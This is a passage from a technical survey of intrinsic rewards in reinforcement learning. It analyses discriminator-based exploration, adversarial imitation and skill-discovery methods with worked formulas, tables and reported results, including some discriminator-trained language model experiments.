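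In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study a small environment in which one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. The agent is rewarded for the entropy of its actions and of the situations that follow. Every policy that maximises this reward looks up the fact with a probability of only 1/3, although a policy that always looked it up would learn more. Viteri and colleagues did not test AGAC, whose entropy correction removes the direct incentive to act at random. But the correction doesn't give the agent a reason to look up the fact, because the bonus for doing so depends on how well the adversary predicts that action, regardless of what the agent would learn from it.

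Later methods for finding varied strategies try to take the environment into account. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for unusual actions can favor changes that make no visible difference, so in harder tasks they add a second reward for errors in predicting the task's own reward. Fu and colleagues reward the distance between the states that different policies visit. Their method found six distinct strategies in a football exercise with three attackers and one defender, but it relies on features that describe the objects in the scene, which an agent with only a camera would first have to learn.

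## Does fooling a classifier lead to new states or to familiar ones?

A classifier can also classify the states an agent visits, regardless of the actions that led there. It predicts whether each state came from the agent's own experience or from a reference distribution, a set of examples for comparison. The agent earns reward when the classifier misclassifies one of its states as a reference example. The contents of the reference distribution determine whether this reward leads the agent to new states or familiar ones.

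### The reward depends on a ratio

Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of examples from the agent and from the reference. For a particular state, let d be its share of the agent's examples and u its share of the reference examples. Let D be the probability that the discriminator gives to the label "agent" in that state. The state then adds this much to the average log-loss:

−½ [d ln D + u ln(1 − D)]

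The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to D is zero, which happens when d/D = u/(1 − D). The ideal output is therefore

D = d / (d + u)

When the agent visits the state, the correct label is "agent", so the log-loss and the reward are

−ln D = ln(1 + u/d)

If u is 0.1, a state that takes up half the agent's time (d = 0.5) gives a reward of 0.18, and one that takes up 1% of its time (d = 0.01) gives 2.40. The reward is 0.693 in any state the agent visits exactly as often as the reference does, and zero in any state the reference never visits.

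Imagine an agent in a house with ten rooms. One reference has examples spread evenly over the rooms. Another comes from an expert cook, who spends most of the time in the kitchen and never enters the cellar.

| Room | Agent's share d | Even reference: u | Reward | Cook: u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Kitchen | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 2.56 |
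| Cellar | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the cellar's reward is the largest in the table under the even reference and zero under the cook's.

As the agent visits the cellar more often, d rises there and the retrained discriminator gives a smaller reward. The agent's average reward is Σ d ln(1 + u/d). An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1 + u/d is Σ (d + u), which is at most 2. The average reward therefore can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, and it reaches that value only when d equals u in every state. To maximize its reward, the agent has to spread its visits as widely or as narrowly as the reference does.

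The reward in the cellar falls because the agent's behaviour changes. The discriminator in the table is already ideal, so more examples from the same policy would not lower its loss. The earlier self-improvement argument is different because it depends on the discriminator learning.

A broad reference is also hard to obtain. The designer can list every square in a small grid, but can't use random pixels as the reference for camera images, because nothing the agent can see looks like them. Both u and the reward would then be zero for every reachable state. The agent's own past experience is no better as a reference. A state the agent has never seen has a u of zero, while a place it used to visit often and has since abandoned gives a large reward, so fooling that discriminator leads the agent back to familiar places.

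### Drawing an agent towards an expert

Ho and Ermon (2016) use this attraction to the reference in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their reference is a set of recordings of an expert performing a task. They keep retraining the discriminator to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and they train the policy with ln D as a cost, which is the same as a reward of −ln D.

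The reward is therefore the discriminator's log-loss on the agent's own experience, and the formula above applies with d and u as the frequencies of state-action pairs. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) defines the objective over states alone, so an agent can learn from the states the expert visited without knowing the expert's actions.

Ho and Ermon prove that the discriminator's best possible performance equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's distributions of state–action pairs. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so an agent that makes the discriminator's task as hard as possible ends up behaving like the expert.

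They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. They trained the experts with the tasks' own rewards, then gave the imitating agents only recordings of the experts, each with about 50 state-action pairs. On most of the physically complex tasks, the agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task, they matched the expert with every amount of data tested. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, never got above 60% there. It did need fewer recordings than the adversarial method on an arm-reaching task.

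These agents needed few recordings, but learning to imitate took them about as many steps in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the task reward. Ho and Ermon explain that the method explores at random to find which actions bring the agent closer to the expert. An ideal discriminator would give no reward in states the expert never visited, so an agent far from the expert's path would have nothing to guide it. A real discriminator helps a little more because it gives similar outputs for similar states.

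### Text as the reference

The same method can train a language model. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the reference is a collection of texts worth imitating. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write a believable abstract for a research paper. The prompt didn't name a subject, but all the reference abstracts came from biomedical papers. They trained a second language model, the judge, alongside the first to tell the generated abstracts from the real ones. The first model's only reward was the probability the judge assigned to its abstract being real.

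The share of biomedical abstracts rose towards 100%, although the writer had not been told which field to choose. The abstracts became less varied at first but later regained about their original variety. By contrast, a second test used a ready-made judge that never retrained. This judge saw a real abstract beside each generated one, and its instructions identified the real ones as biomedical. The writer's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about Pacific oysters and microplastics. A frozen judge's output does not depend on the writer's current d, so it cannot lower the reward when the writer repeats itself. The judges also differed in other ways, so freezing may not fully explain the result.

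*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) tested freezing more directly. Despite the title, its reference responses come from other language models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The discriminator receives only eight numbers for each response: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the proportions of five topics. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response came from the reference.

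These two rewards differ from the log-loss, but all three rise with u/d, so they rank responses in the same order. The table gives their ideal values when u is 0.1, and when the reference contains nothing similar.

| Reward | d = 0.5 | d = 0.01 | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss, ln(1 + u/d) | 0.18 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Probability of "reference", u/(d + u) | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −1.79 | −0.10 | No lower limit |

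Log-loss gives very large rewards for rare matches, and the logarithm in the last row gives very large penalties for responses unlike anything in the reference. Extreme rewards can make training unstable, so *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain probability, which avoids both.

In the experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the discriminator was frozen, while the reference responses averaged 532. The discriminator had learned to associate length with the reference, and nothing corrected this as the responses grew. By the end, it ranked a random reference response above a random one from the model only about 8% of the time. When the discriminator kept retraining, responses averaged about 648 tokens, and it ranked the reference response higher 54% of the time, close to chance.

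A separate language model compared the results with the original model's responses. Leaving out ties, it preferred the responses trained with the updated discriminator 85.8% of the time, and those trained with the frozen one 58.1% of the time. When the researchers removed length from the eight numbers, the two versions did almost equally well, so the damage came mainly from that one feature. In the ten-room house, a frozen discriminator would likewise keep paying 2.40 for every visit to the cellar, even if the agent never left it. (Classifiers that judge whether an agent has reached its goal can have a similar weakness.)

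Damani and colleagues used human-written text, including 22,000 corrections to faulty programs. A model rewarded only for passing as a human programmer learned to make small corrections, as people do, but its programs did not work more often. Accuracy improved only after they added a second reward for passing tests. Their discriminator also relied on length when it read whole stories, which made the stories' length vary widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable.

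Whether an output seems to resemble the reference also depends on who is checking. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and had to pick the generated one. People with or working towards a biomedical PhD were wrong 55% of the time, no better than guessing, but five language models were wrong only 35% of the time on average. So the generated abstracts still differed from the real ones in ways that the human evaluators missed.

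### A generator that supplies the reference

Exploration needs a reference that reaches a little beyond what the agent already knows. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, produce one with a generative adversarial network. Their method is called GAEX. The generator produces fake states, and the discriminator learns to tell them from the states the agent has visited. If g is how often the generator produces a state, the ideal probability that the state came from the agent is

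D = d / (d + g)

and the agent's intrinsic reward for visiting it is

r = β (1 − D)²

The agent therefore gets the most reward for a state it has visited when the discriminator assigns a low probability to that visit. The reward rises with the log-loss but can't exceed β. With β at 1 and g at 0.1, the reward is 0.03 for a state with d = 0.5 and 0.83 for one with d = 0.01.

The method works only if the generator, which is trained to produce states just like the visited ones, partly succeeds. If it succeeded completely, g would equal d everywhere, D would always be 1/2, and every state would give the same reward of β/4. If the fake states looked nothing like real ones, D would be close to 1 for every visited state and the reward would almost disappear.

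Suppose the agent divides its time between three states in the proportions 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the generator produces them slightly more evenly, at 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. The rewards are then 0.24, 0.33 and 0.56, so the rarest state earns the highest reward. The rewards differ only because the generator is inaccurate, and further training tends to remove that inaccuracy.

Hong, Zhu and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how often they updated each network. They updated the generator and the discriminator equally often. Updating either one ten times as often as the other failed even in their simplest test. In the Atari game Venture, the only schedule they tried that worked was updating the agent every 4 steps and the other two networks every 100. If all three networks trained at the same rate, the generator could catch up with the agent's slowly changing behaviour.

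The simplest test is a chain of states in which the agent starts near the left end. Staying at the left end earns 0.001 per step, and staying at the right end earns 1. On chains of 200 and 1,000 states, an agent without an exploration reward settled at the left end. An agent with a discriminator but no generator explored at most a quarter of the chain. GAEX reached the right end of every chain tested, over ten runs for each length.

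The results on Atari games were mixed. The table compares GAEX's score after 200 million frames with the best score the researchers list from four earlier methods, which trained for 100 to 400 million frames.

| Game | GAEX | Best earlier method listed | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1,540 | 1,356 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 1,260 | 859 | 3,351 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| Solaris | 4,692 | 5,502 | 12,327 |
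| Private Eye | 3,782 | 15,807 | 69,571 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 420 | 6,635 | 4,753 |

GAEX did best on two of the six games and was far behind on two others. The earlier scores come from separate papers that used different learning algorithms, so the table is only a rough comparison of the exploration rewards.

Hong, Zhu and colleagues trained the agent on Super Mario Bros with the intrinsic reward alone. After 250 million frames it completed the first level and 40% of the second, further than an agent trained with random network distillation. The curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues had covered 30% of the first level without the game's reward. The game suits this kind of reward because new scenery lies to the right and dying sends the agent back to places it has already seen.

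### Paying the agent when a state is easy to recognise as new

*EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017) rewards an agent more when a classifier succeeds in telling the agent's current state from its past ones. This reverses the reward for fooling the classifier, which would draw the agent towards familiar states.

For each state x that the agent has just visited, they train a discriminator on a balanced set of examples. Half are copies of x, with the label "current". The other half are past states, with the label "past". If x makes up a share P of the past states, some of the "past" examples are identical to x and the discriminator can't be certain. This is the earlier formula with d = 1 and u = P, so the ideal output for x is

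D = 1 / (1 + P)

Solving for P gives

P = (1 − D) / D

A classifier can therefore estimate how often the agent has seen images similar to a given one, without predicting or generating any. The agent's bonus is −ln P.

| Share of past states P | Ideal output D | Classifier's log-loss | EX2 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 1.386 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

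A misclassification reward would reward the agent more for the familiar state in the first row than for the rare one in the last. The EX2 bonus does the opposite. Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine describe the agent and the discriminator as cooperating, as they do in methods that reward an agent for recognisable skills. The bonus for a state still fades if the agent visits it often, because the store of past states fills up with that state.

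The formula works directly only when states repeat exactly, and camera frames rarely do. A powerful enough discriminator could tell every frame apart, which would make every state look new. The method therefore adds random noise to the discriminator's internal representation of each frame, so that similar frames overlap. To avoid training a separate network for every state, one version uses a single network that compares any two states. Another trains each discriminator on K neighbouring states at once, which changes the ideal output to 1/(1 + KP).

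The table compares the single-network version with two other exploration methods, VIME and hashing. VIME rewards the agent for gaining information about a model of the environment, and hashing counts visits to compressed descriptions of states.

| Task | EX2 | VIME | Hashing | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom maze | 0.788 | 0.443 | 0.331 | 0.250 |
| Running robot with sparse rewards | 173.2 | 98.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
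| Swimming robot that gathers objects | 0.240 | 0.196 | 0.258 | 0 |
| Venture | 900 | Not tested | 445 | 121 |
| Frostbite | 4,901 | Not tested | 5,214 | 2,869 |
| Freeway | 33.3 | Not tested | 33.5 | 16.5 |

EX2 had its clearest advantage in the Doom maze when the agent started in the farthest room. This fits the argument for using a classifier, since it is hard to build a model that generates the maze's first-person views. On Frostbite, Freeway and the swimming task, EX2 did about as well as hashing.

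In the published NIPS reviews of *EX2* (2017), one reviewer objected to measuring novelty by states alone. Most of the theory behind count-based exploration uses counts of state-action pairs, because an agent may know a state well and still not know what a particular action does there. Another reviewer asked whether a powerful discriminator might memorise every state, and how much past experience the method has to store.

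### How far real discriminators are from the ideal

The formula for P is very sensitive to small errors in the network's output for highly novel states. If the ideal output is 0.999 but the network gives 0.998, the estimate of P doubles and the bonus falls by 0.69. If the network gives 0.9999, the bonus rises by 2.30. For a familiar state with an ideal output of 0.8, an error of 0.001 changes the bonus by less than 0.01.

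EX2's results suggest that the design of the network matters a great deal. The single-network version scored 173.2 on the running task, while the version with K neighbouring states scored 3.56. The formula accounts for the difference between the two versions, so ideal discriminators would have estimated P equally well in both.

In a small two-dimensional maze, the researchers compared the estimates with actual visits and found that they followed the true pattern but blurred it. An agent that counted visits to each part of the maze scored −69.6, compared with −104.2 and −132.2 for the two versions of EX2 and −175.6 without any bonus. Some blurring is useful in larger environments, because visiting one state then makes similar states less novel, and Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine usually found that it helped. But too much blurring gives every state the same bonus, and too little gives every new frame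 a high one. The ideal formula doesn't determine the right amount of noise, so the designer has to choose it.

Liu and Liu (2025), in *Adventurer*, conclude that a discriminator needs help to recognise novelty. They add an encoder to a generative adversarial network. The encoder E compresses a state s into a short list of numbers, and the generator G tries to rebuild the state from them. The novelty score is

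B(s) = α L_G + (1 − α) L_D

L_G is the difference between the state and its reconstruction. L_D is the difference between the discriminator's internal features for the state and for its reconstruction. A network trained only on visited states should reconstruct those well and new ones badly. Liu and Liu set α to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on L_G, although the two terms may differ in scale.

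To test the score, they trained the networks on some images from one room of Montezuma's Revenge, then scored other images from that room and images from a second room. With reconstruction alone, unseen images of the familiar room scored too high. With discriminator features alone, the scores for the two rooms were too close together. Combining the two separated the rooms better than either alone, and better than random network distillation. However, they chose α with this same test, so the result doesn't show how well that α would work on other images.

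Over six runs per game, Adventurer scored more than 20% higher than random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar, and random network distillation scored higher than GAEX. In Solaris, no agent with an exploration reward did better than the agent without one. On a simulated task of picking up and placing an object, Adventurer and random network distillation both reached a 40% success rate after about 100,000 samples, while an agent without an exploration reward needed 400,000.

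Liu and Liu suggest that GAEX did worse because its discriminator gives similar scores to visited and unvisited states. Their test supports this only indirectly, since it measured the internal features of their own discriminator, not the output of GAEX's. But their explanation fits the formula, because when a generator closely matches the agent's experience, an ideal discriminator outputs about 1/2 for every state the agent visits.

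## Why do some methods pay the agent when its classifier is right?

Like EX2, methods for skill discovery pay an agent when a classifier succeeds. Their aim is to teach one agent many distinct skills before it has a task. In the version by Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent follows one of K skills, drawn with probability p(z). A discriminator that receives only the state s gives the correct skill a probability q(z | s), and the reward is

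r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

With 64 equally likely skills, −ln p(z) is ln 64, or 4.16. The agent's reward is therefore 4.16 if the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 1, 0 if it assigns all 64 skills the same probability, and −2.75 if it assigns the correct skill a probability of only 0.001.

The agent and the discriminator cooperate, so the agent goes where the discriminator already classifies correctly. Under the self-improvement argument, it should do the opposite. Cooperation works well for keeping skills distinct but poorly for exploration, and much of the later research tries to improve exploration without losing the skills.

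### What the reward teaches

The reward, averaged over skills and states, is a lower bound on the mutual information between them, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill that led there. Eysenbach and colleagues classify states instead of actions because some actions have no visible effect. An observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move, so two skills that differ only in grip get no reward for that difference. AGAC's bonus, by contrast, can reward it.

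They also keep p(z) fixed. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned p(z) instead. It drew the most distinct skills more often, so the others got less practice, and it soon used only a handful.

The agent doesn't have to move far for its skills to be recognisable. Two skills that take it a centimetre to the left and right of the starting point get the same reward as two that take it across the room, provided the discriminator can tell the positions apart. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a reward for the entropy of the agent's actions. Random actions scatter the agent, so its skills have to take it to places further apart to stay recognisable. In theory, the best solution in a grid world divides the whole grid evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time on every square in its share.

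In simulated robots, the method produced running, hopping and backflips without any task reward. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues also took the best skill for each of three movement tasks and trained it further with the task's reward. The resulting policies learned faster than policies that started from random weights. This comparison didn't count the steps spent learning the skills, so the method saves resources only if practice without a task takes few resources or serves many tasks.

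### Why the two rewards cancel

A natural idea is to add a misclassification reward, so that the agent also explores. With equal weights, however, the discriminator's output disappears from the sum:

[ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)] + [−ln q(z | s)] = −ln p(z)

The table shows this for 64 skills.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Skill reward | Misclassification reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.05 | 0.11 | 4.16 |
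| 1/64 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.001 | −2.75 | 6.91 | 4.16 |

The agent gets a reward of 4.16 at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to make its skills distinct. If all attempts are equally long, only the entropy reward affects the policy, and the agent learns to act at random.

Changing the weight of the misclassification reward doesn't help. With weight w, adding it to the skill reward gives (1 − w) ln q(z | s) − ln p(z). A weight below 1 only weakens the skill reward, and a weight above 1 reverses it, so the agent is rewarded for making its skills unrecognisable.

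Adding the log-loss is wrong because it mixes reducible and irreducible error. Suppose the discriminator gives each of two skills a probability of 0.5 in two different states. The first state is new, and only one skill ever leads there. The second is familiar, and both skills visit it equally often. The log-loss is 0.693 in both states, but more data would remove it only in the first.

The appendix to *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* includes an identity that gives the correct amount to add:

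mutual information = average skill reward + average of D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the skills in a state and the discriminator's estimates of them. It is 0.693 in the new state and zero in the shared one. Adding D would give the agent the full reward for a distinct skill that the discriminator hasn't yet learned to recognise, and nothing for overlapping skills. But the agent can't compute D, the same obstacle Achiam and Sastry faced.

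### The penalty on new states

*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* analyzes what happens when D is missing. The discriminator trains only on states the agent has visited, so in a new state it has no evidence for any skill. The analysis assumes that it then falls back on p(z), which makes the reward ln p(z) − ln p(z) = 0. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the discriminator is nearly certain, and the reward is close to ln K. With K = 64 skills, an agent that leaves such a state for a new one therefore loses about 4.16 in reward per step.

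The loss would be temporary if the agent kept returning to the new state, because the discriminator would learn which skill leads there and the reward would rise. But the agent's training lowers the probability of going back before that can happen.

The assumption about unseen states is only approximate, because a neural network can be confidently right or wrong about an unfamiliar input. A confident mistake makes the penalty worse because the reward falls below zero.

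The penalty also depends on how much reward the agent has to give up. Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway and separated in the room. This is consistent with the analysis, because overlapping skills earn little reward, so the agent gave up almost none by leaving the hallway. An agent gives up more reward by leaving once its skills occupy separate places near the start.

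The problem gets worse when the skill reward is added to a task reward given only on success. Suppose a robot has three skills, a successful attempt earns 1, and the skill reward has a weight of 0.1. A fully recognised skill then earns 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11, per step. Over ten steps through unfamiliar states, the robot loses 1.10 in skill reward, more than it would earn by completing the task. The skill reward can also distract the robot from the task, because skills that reach for three different wrong objects are as easy to recognise as skills that reach for the right one in three good ways.

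Predicting the state from the skill instead doesn't remove the bias. Mutual information also equals the average of ln p(s | z) − ln p(s), so the reward in this version is highest in states that the model predicts well but the agent rarely visits. The model predicts entirely new states poorly, so the reward still favours small variations on familiar ones.

*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* uses mutual information only to sort human demonstrations into three patterns. A policy learns to imitate each pattern and then practises with the task's reward alone, so the robot isn't penalized for exploring. In tests on simulated household tasks, the resulting data was more useful for pretraining two robot-control models than the same amount of data from ordinary reinforcement learning. After brief further training on new tasks, one model's average success was 16.5% with this data and 13.5% with the ordinary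 data, and the other's was 16.7% and 9.4%. This is evidence that varied data helps, but it doesn't test the effect of the penalty, because the comparison left out agents that explored with a skill reward.

### Paying for disagreement

A method called DISDAIN uses ensemble disagreement to repay the agent for the discriminator's ignorance. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, train several discriminators instead of one. In familiar states the discriminators should come to agree, while in new ones they may still differ. The agent receives the usual skill reward, calculated from the average of their probabilities, plus a weight λ times this bonus:

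bonus = H(average of the discriminators' probabilities) − (average of H for each discriminator)

Here H is entropy, and the formula measures how much information learning the correct skill would provide about which discriminator is right. It can't be negative, because the entropy of the averaged probabilities is never lower than the average of the separate entropies.

The table gives an example with two skills and two discriminators. Each pair of numbers shows the probabilities of skill 1 and skill 2, and the agent is following skill 1.

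| State | First discriminator | Second discriminator | Average | Skill reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, mostly skill 1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Familiar, both skills | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 |

In the new state, the average has an entropy of 0.693 and each discriminator has an entropy of 0.325, so the bonus is 0.368. The skill reward alone is the same in this state as in the one that both skills visit.

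The bonus works only if the discriminators make different predictions in new states. If they all predicted 0.5 / 0.5, as the analysis in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* assumes, a new state would earn no bonus. Getting the discriminators to disagree in new states and agree in familiar ones took some care. For Atari games, Strouse and colleagues found that discriminators with hidden layers never stabilized, so they used 40 linear ones that shared image features.

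### Four Rooms and Atari

The first test was Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 states. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 20 steps, enough to reach every state but one. The discriminators classify only its final state, so the agent can learn at most 103 skills. Strouse and colleagues gave it 128 skill numbers and measured its success by the effective number of skills, which is e to the power of the average skill reward. An average reward of 3.40 corresponds to 30 skills, and 4.50 to 90.

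Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the disagreement bonus, they explored all four rooms, and the best runs learned about 90 skills. Using two discriminators without rewarding their disagreement helped only a little. The bonus had a weight λ of 10, so it could reach 10 × ln 2, or 6.93, while the skill reward could not exceed ln 128, or 4.85. A new state could therefore give the agent more reward than a perfectly recognised one, until the discriminators' predictions for it agreed.

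In Four Rooms, a bonus based on visit counts did about as well as one based on disagreement. The results are therefore good evidence that the skill reward discourages exploration and that a bonus can fix this, but they give no reason to prefer disagreement to counting. Both bonuses also slowed learning and made the results vary more from run to run.

Counting is impractical with images, so on Atari Strouse and colleagues used random network distillation for comparison. They trained agents with 64 skill numbers on 57 games, three runs per game. The table shows how each change affected the effective number of skills.

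| Addition to the skill reward | Games with an increase | More than 5 extra skills | More than 10 extra skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement bonus | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several discriminators, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 28 | 2 | 1 |

Random network distillation increased the number of skills in about half the games, as one would expect if it had no effect. When Strouse and colleagues raised its weight until it was about as large as the skill reward, the number of skills fell. They suggest that it suits tasks with fixed rewards, whereas the skill reward changes throughout training. It may also do poorly because it rewards any unfamiliar image, even one from which the discriminator already recognises the skill.

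The effective number of skills is calculated directly from the reward the agents maximise, so an increase doesn't prove that the skills are useful. Strouse and colleagues therefore also measured the game score of an agent that switched between its skills at random. The disagreement bonus tended to raise this score, and in the games where they could track the character's position, it also increased the number of places the agent visited over the whole of training.

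### Does the first skill use up the bonus?

Once one skill has visited a new state often enough, the discriminators agree about that state and the bonus disappears for every other skill too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, argue that the bonus therefore doesn't help most skills. A skill stuck in a crowded corner gets no bonus for nearby states, and another skill may already have used up the bonus for states further away.

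The skill reward can make this worse. Suppose the discriminator, choosing among 64 skills, gives a probability of 0.9 to the first skill to reach a doorway and divides the rest evenly among the others. Any other skill that passes through then receives a reward of ln(0.1/63) + ln 64, or −2.29. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, the reward depended only on the final state, so a skill could pass through states associated with another skill without a penalty. Kim, Lee and colleagues built their agents on the reward of Eysenbach and colleagues, which scores every state along the way.

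One method has a single skill lead the others. It starts random walks from the place where each skill ends and chooses as the guide the skill whose walk finishes in the least crowded spot. Skills that the discriminator still confuses with others then receive a penalty for acting differently from the guide, and the penalty is larger for the skills the discriminator recognises least. This leads them towards the unexplored area, where the skill reward can separate them.

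The table shows how much of each maze the skills covered. Kim, Lee and colleagues divided each maze into 100 squares and averaged the results over ten runs. The agent in the first three mazes is a point that moves in two dimensions, and in the others it is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Maze | Skill reward alone | With disagreement bonus | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, empty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
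| Point, S-shaped | 52.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 |
| Point, narrow passages | 52.4 | 61.7 | 86.3 |
| Robot, empty | 72.7 | 70.1 | 98.9 |
| Robot, U-shaped | 46.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| Robot, Π-shaped | 22.5 | 22.9 | 39.0 |

The disagreement bonus helped the point agent in difficult mazes but did not help the robot. This is what we would expect if the objection were right, but the robot's training may also have been too short. Strouse and colleagues' agents needed billions of steps even in a grid world, and Kim, Lee and colleagues say that their training on other robot tasks was probably too short for the bonus to work. A more direct test would record which skills collected the bonus and whether the other skills later followed them.

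### Other ways to avoid the penalty

Some researchers replace the skill reward itself. *COLLIE* (2026) describes a family of methods that reward skills for moving further apart, measured by physical distance, the number of steps between states, or how unlikely the transitions are. The reward can keep growing after the discriminator has learned to tell two skills apart. In the Π-shaped maze, Kim, Lee and colleagues found that one such method covered 38.8 squares without an exploration bonus, about as many as the standard reward did with their guide. Adding the guide to this method raised coverage to 45.8 squares.

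*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how densely each skill covers different states. A skill earns reward for moving away from regions that other skills have explored, plus a bonus that works like a visit count. The original reward is still used. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) applies that original reward to walking robots, with several discriminators that each receive a different part of the robot's observations and calculate their own rewards.

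Training a language model this way doesn't require a learned discriminator, because the program can read the model's probability for each token directly. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a strategy number in the prompt and rewards the model for tokens that are more likely under that number than on average across the strategies. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the chosen strategy and 0.1 under each of four others, the average is 0.2 and the reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The method doesn't penalise unusual responses for being unfamiliar to a discriminator, but a separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. On school mathematics problems, the method raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct by about 3% for two models, but lowered it for a third.

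### The trouble with the logarithm

The skill reward is also logarithmic, so small errors in low probabilities cause large errors in the reward, and low probabilities are common early in training. Doubling the probability of the correct skill from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the reward by 0.693, as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1.

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* analyses this by comparing the discriminator's probability with that of an ideal discriminator, p. If the difference is zero on average, the error in the logarithmic reward is still about

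−(average squared difference) / 2p²

Suppose an agent's reward is ln q, where q is the probability its discriminator gives. If the ideal probability is 0.5 and the discriminator gives 0.4 or 0.6 equally often, the reward is too low by 0.020 on average. If the ideal probability is 0.2 and the discriminator gives 0.1 or 0.3 equally often, the reward is too low by 0.144 on average and varies almost three times as much. Noise in the discriminator therefore lowers the average reward, even when its probabilities are correct on average. A misclassification reward of −ln q has the opposite error, so the same noise makes it too high on average.

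The paper proposes a reward without the logarithm:

r = max(q(z | s) − p(z), 0)

With 64 skills, this reward is 0.984 when the classifier gives the correct skill a probability q of 1, 0.884 when q is 0.9, and zero when q is 1/64 or less. An error of 0.1 in q changes the reward by at most 0.1.

The researchers tested this reward on three tasks: recognising a digit from a series of small glimpses, counting partly hidden objects by moving around a table, and learning skills in Four Rooms. Agents trained with it learned faster and reached better results than agents trained with a clipped logarithmic reward (which replaces negative values with zero) or a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The advantage was largest in Four Rooms, which has 128 labels, so probabilities tend to be small. There, using a single discriminator, the new reward did almost as well as DISDAIN. When the researchers supplied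 a fully trained discriminator for the digit task, all three rewards did about equally well, so the new reward's advantage on that task probably comes from working better while the discriminator is still learning.

The averaging argument doesn't fully explain the results. With the linear reward in Four Rooms, replacing negative values with zero added about 23 skills, even though the lowest possible value with 128 skills was only −0.008. The same change added only about 1.5 skills with the logarithmic reward.

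Clipping also creates an error. Suppose two skills visit a state equally often, but the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other for no good reason. The unclipped linear reward is 0.4 for one skill and −0.4 for the other, which correctly averages to zero. After clipping, the average is 0.2, so the agent is rewarded for the discriminator's unjustified confidence, which is most likely in new states. Clipping may therefore help partly because it acts as a crude exploration bonus. Strouse and colleagues had also found that clipping the logarithmic reward helped. They first justified it as a tighter bound on mutual information, but later corrected this because the argument holds for the average reward, not for each individual reward.

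### Paying for actions that a model can infer

The same difficulty arises when an agent earns reward because a model correctly infers its actions. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to solve puzzles, navigate rooms and control a robot arm. After each action, the model receives its own descriptions of the situation before and after, but not the action itself, and scores how well each possible action explains the change.

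This is the reverse of the playroom reward, which an agent could collect by pressing an object into the floor. An agent that earns reward for correct inference should avoid actions with no visible effect, such as walking into a wall. In Sokoban, more than 95% of the new agent's actions had a useful effect, while an agent that only predicted what would happen next never got much above 80%.

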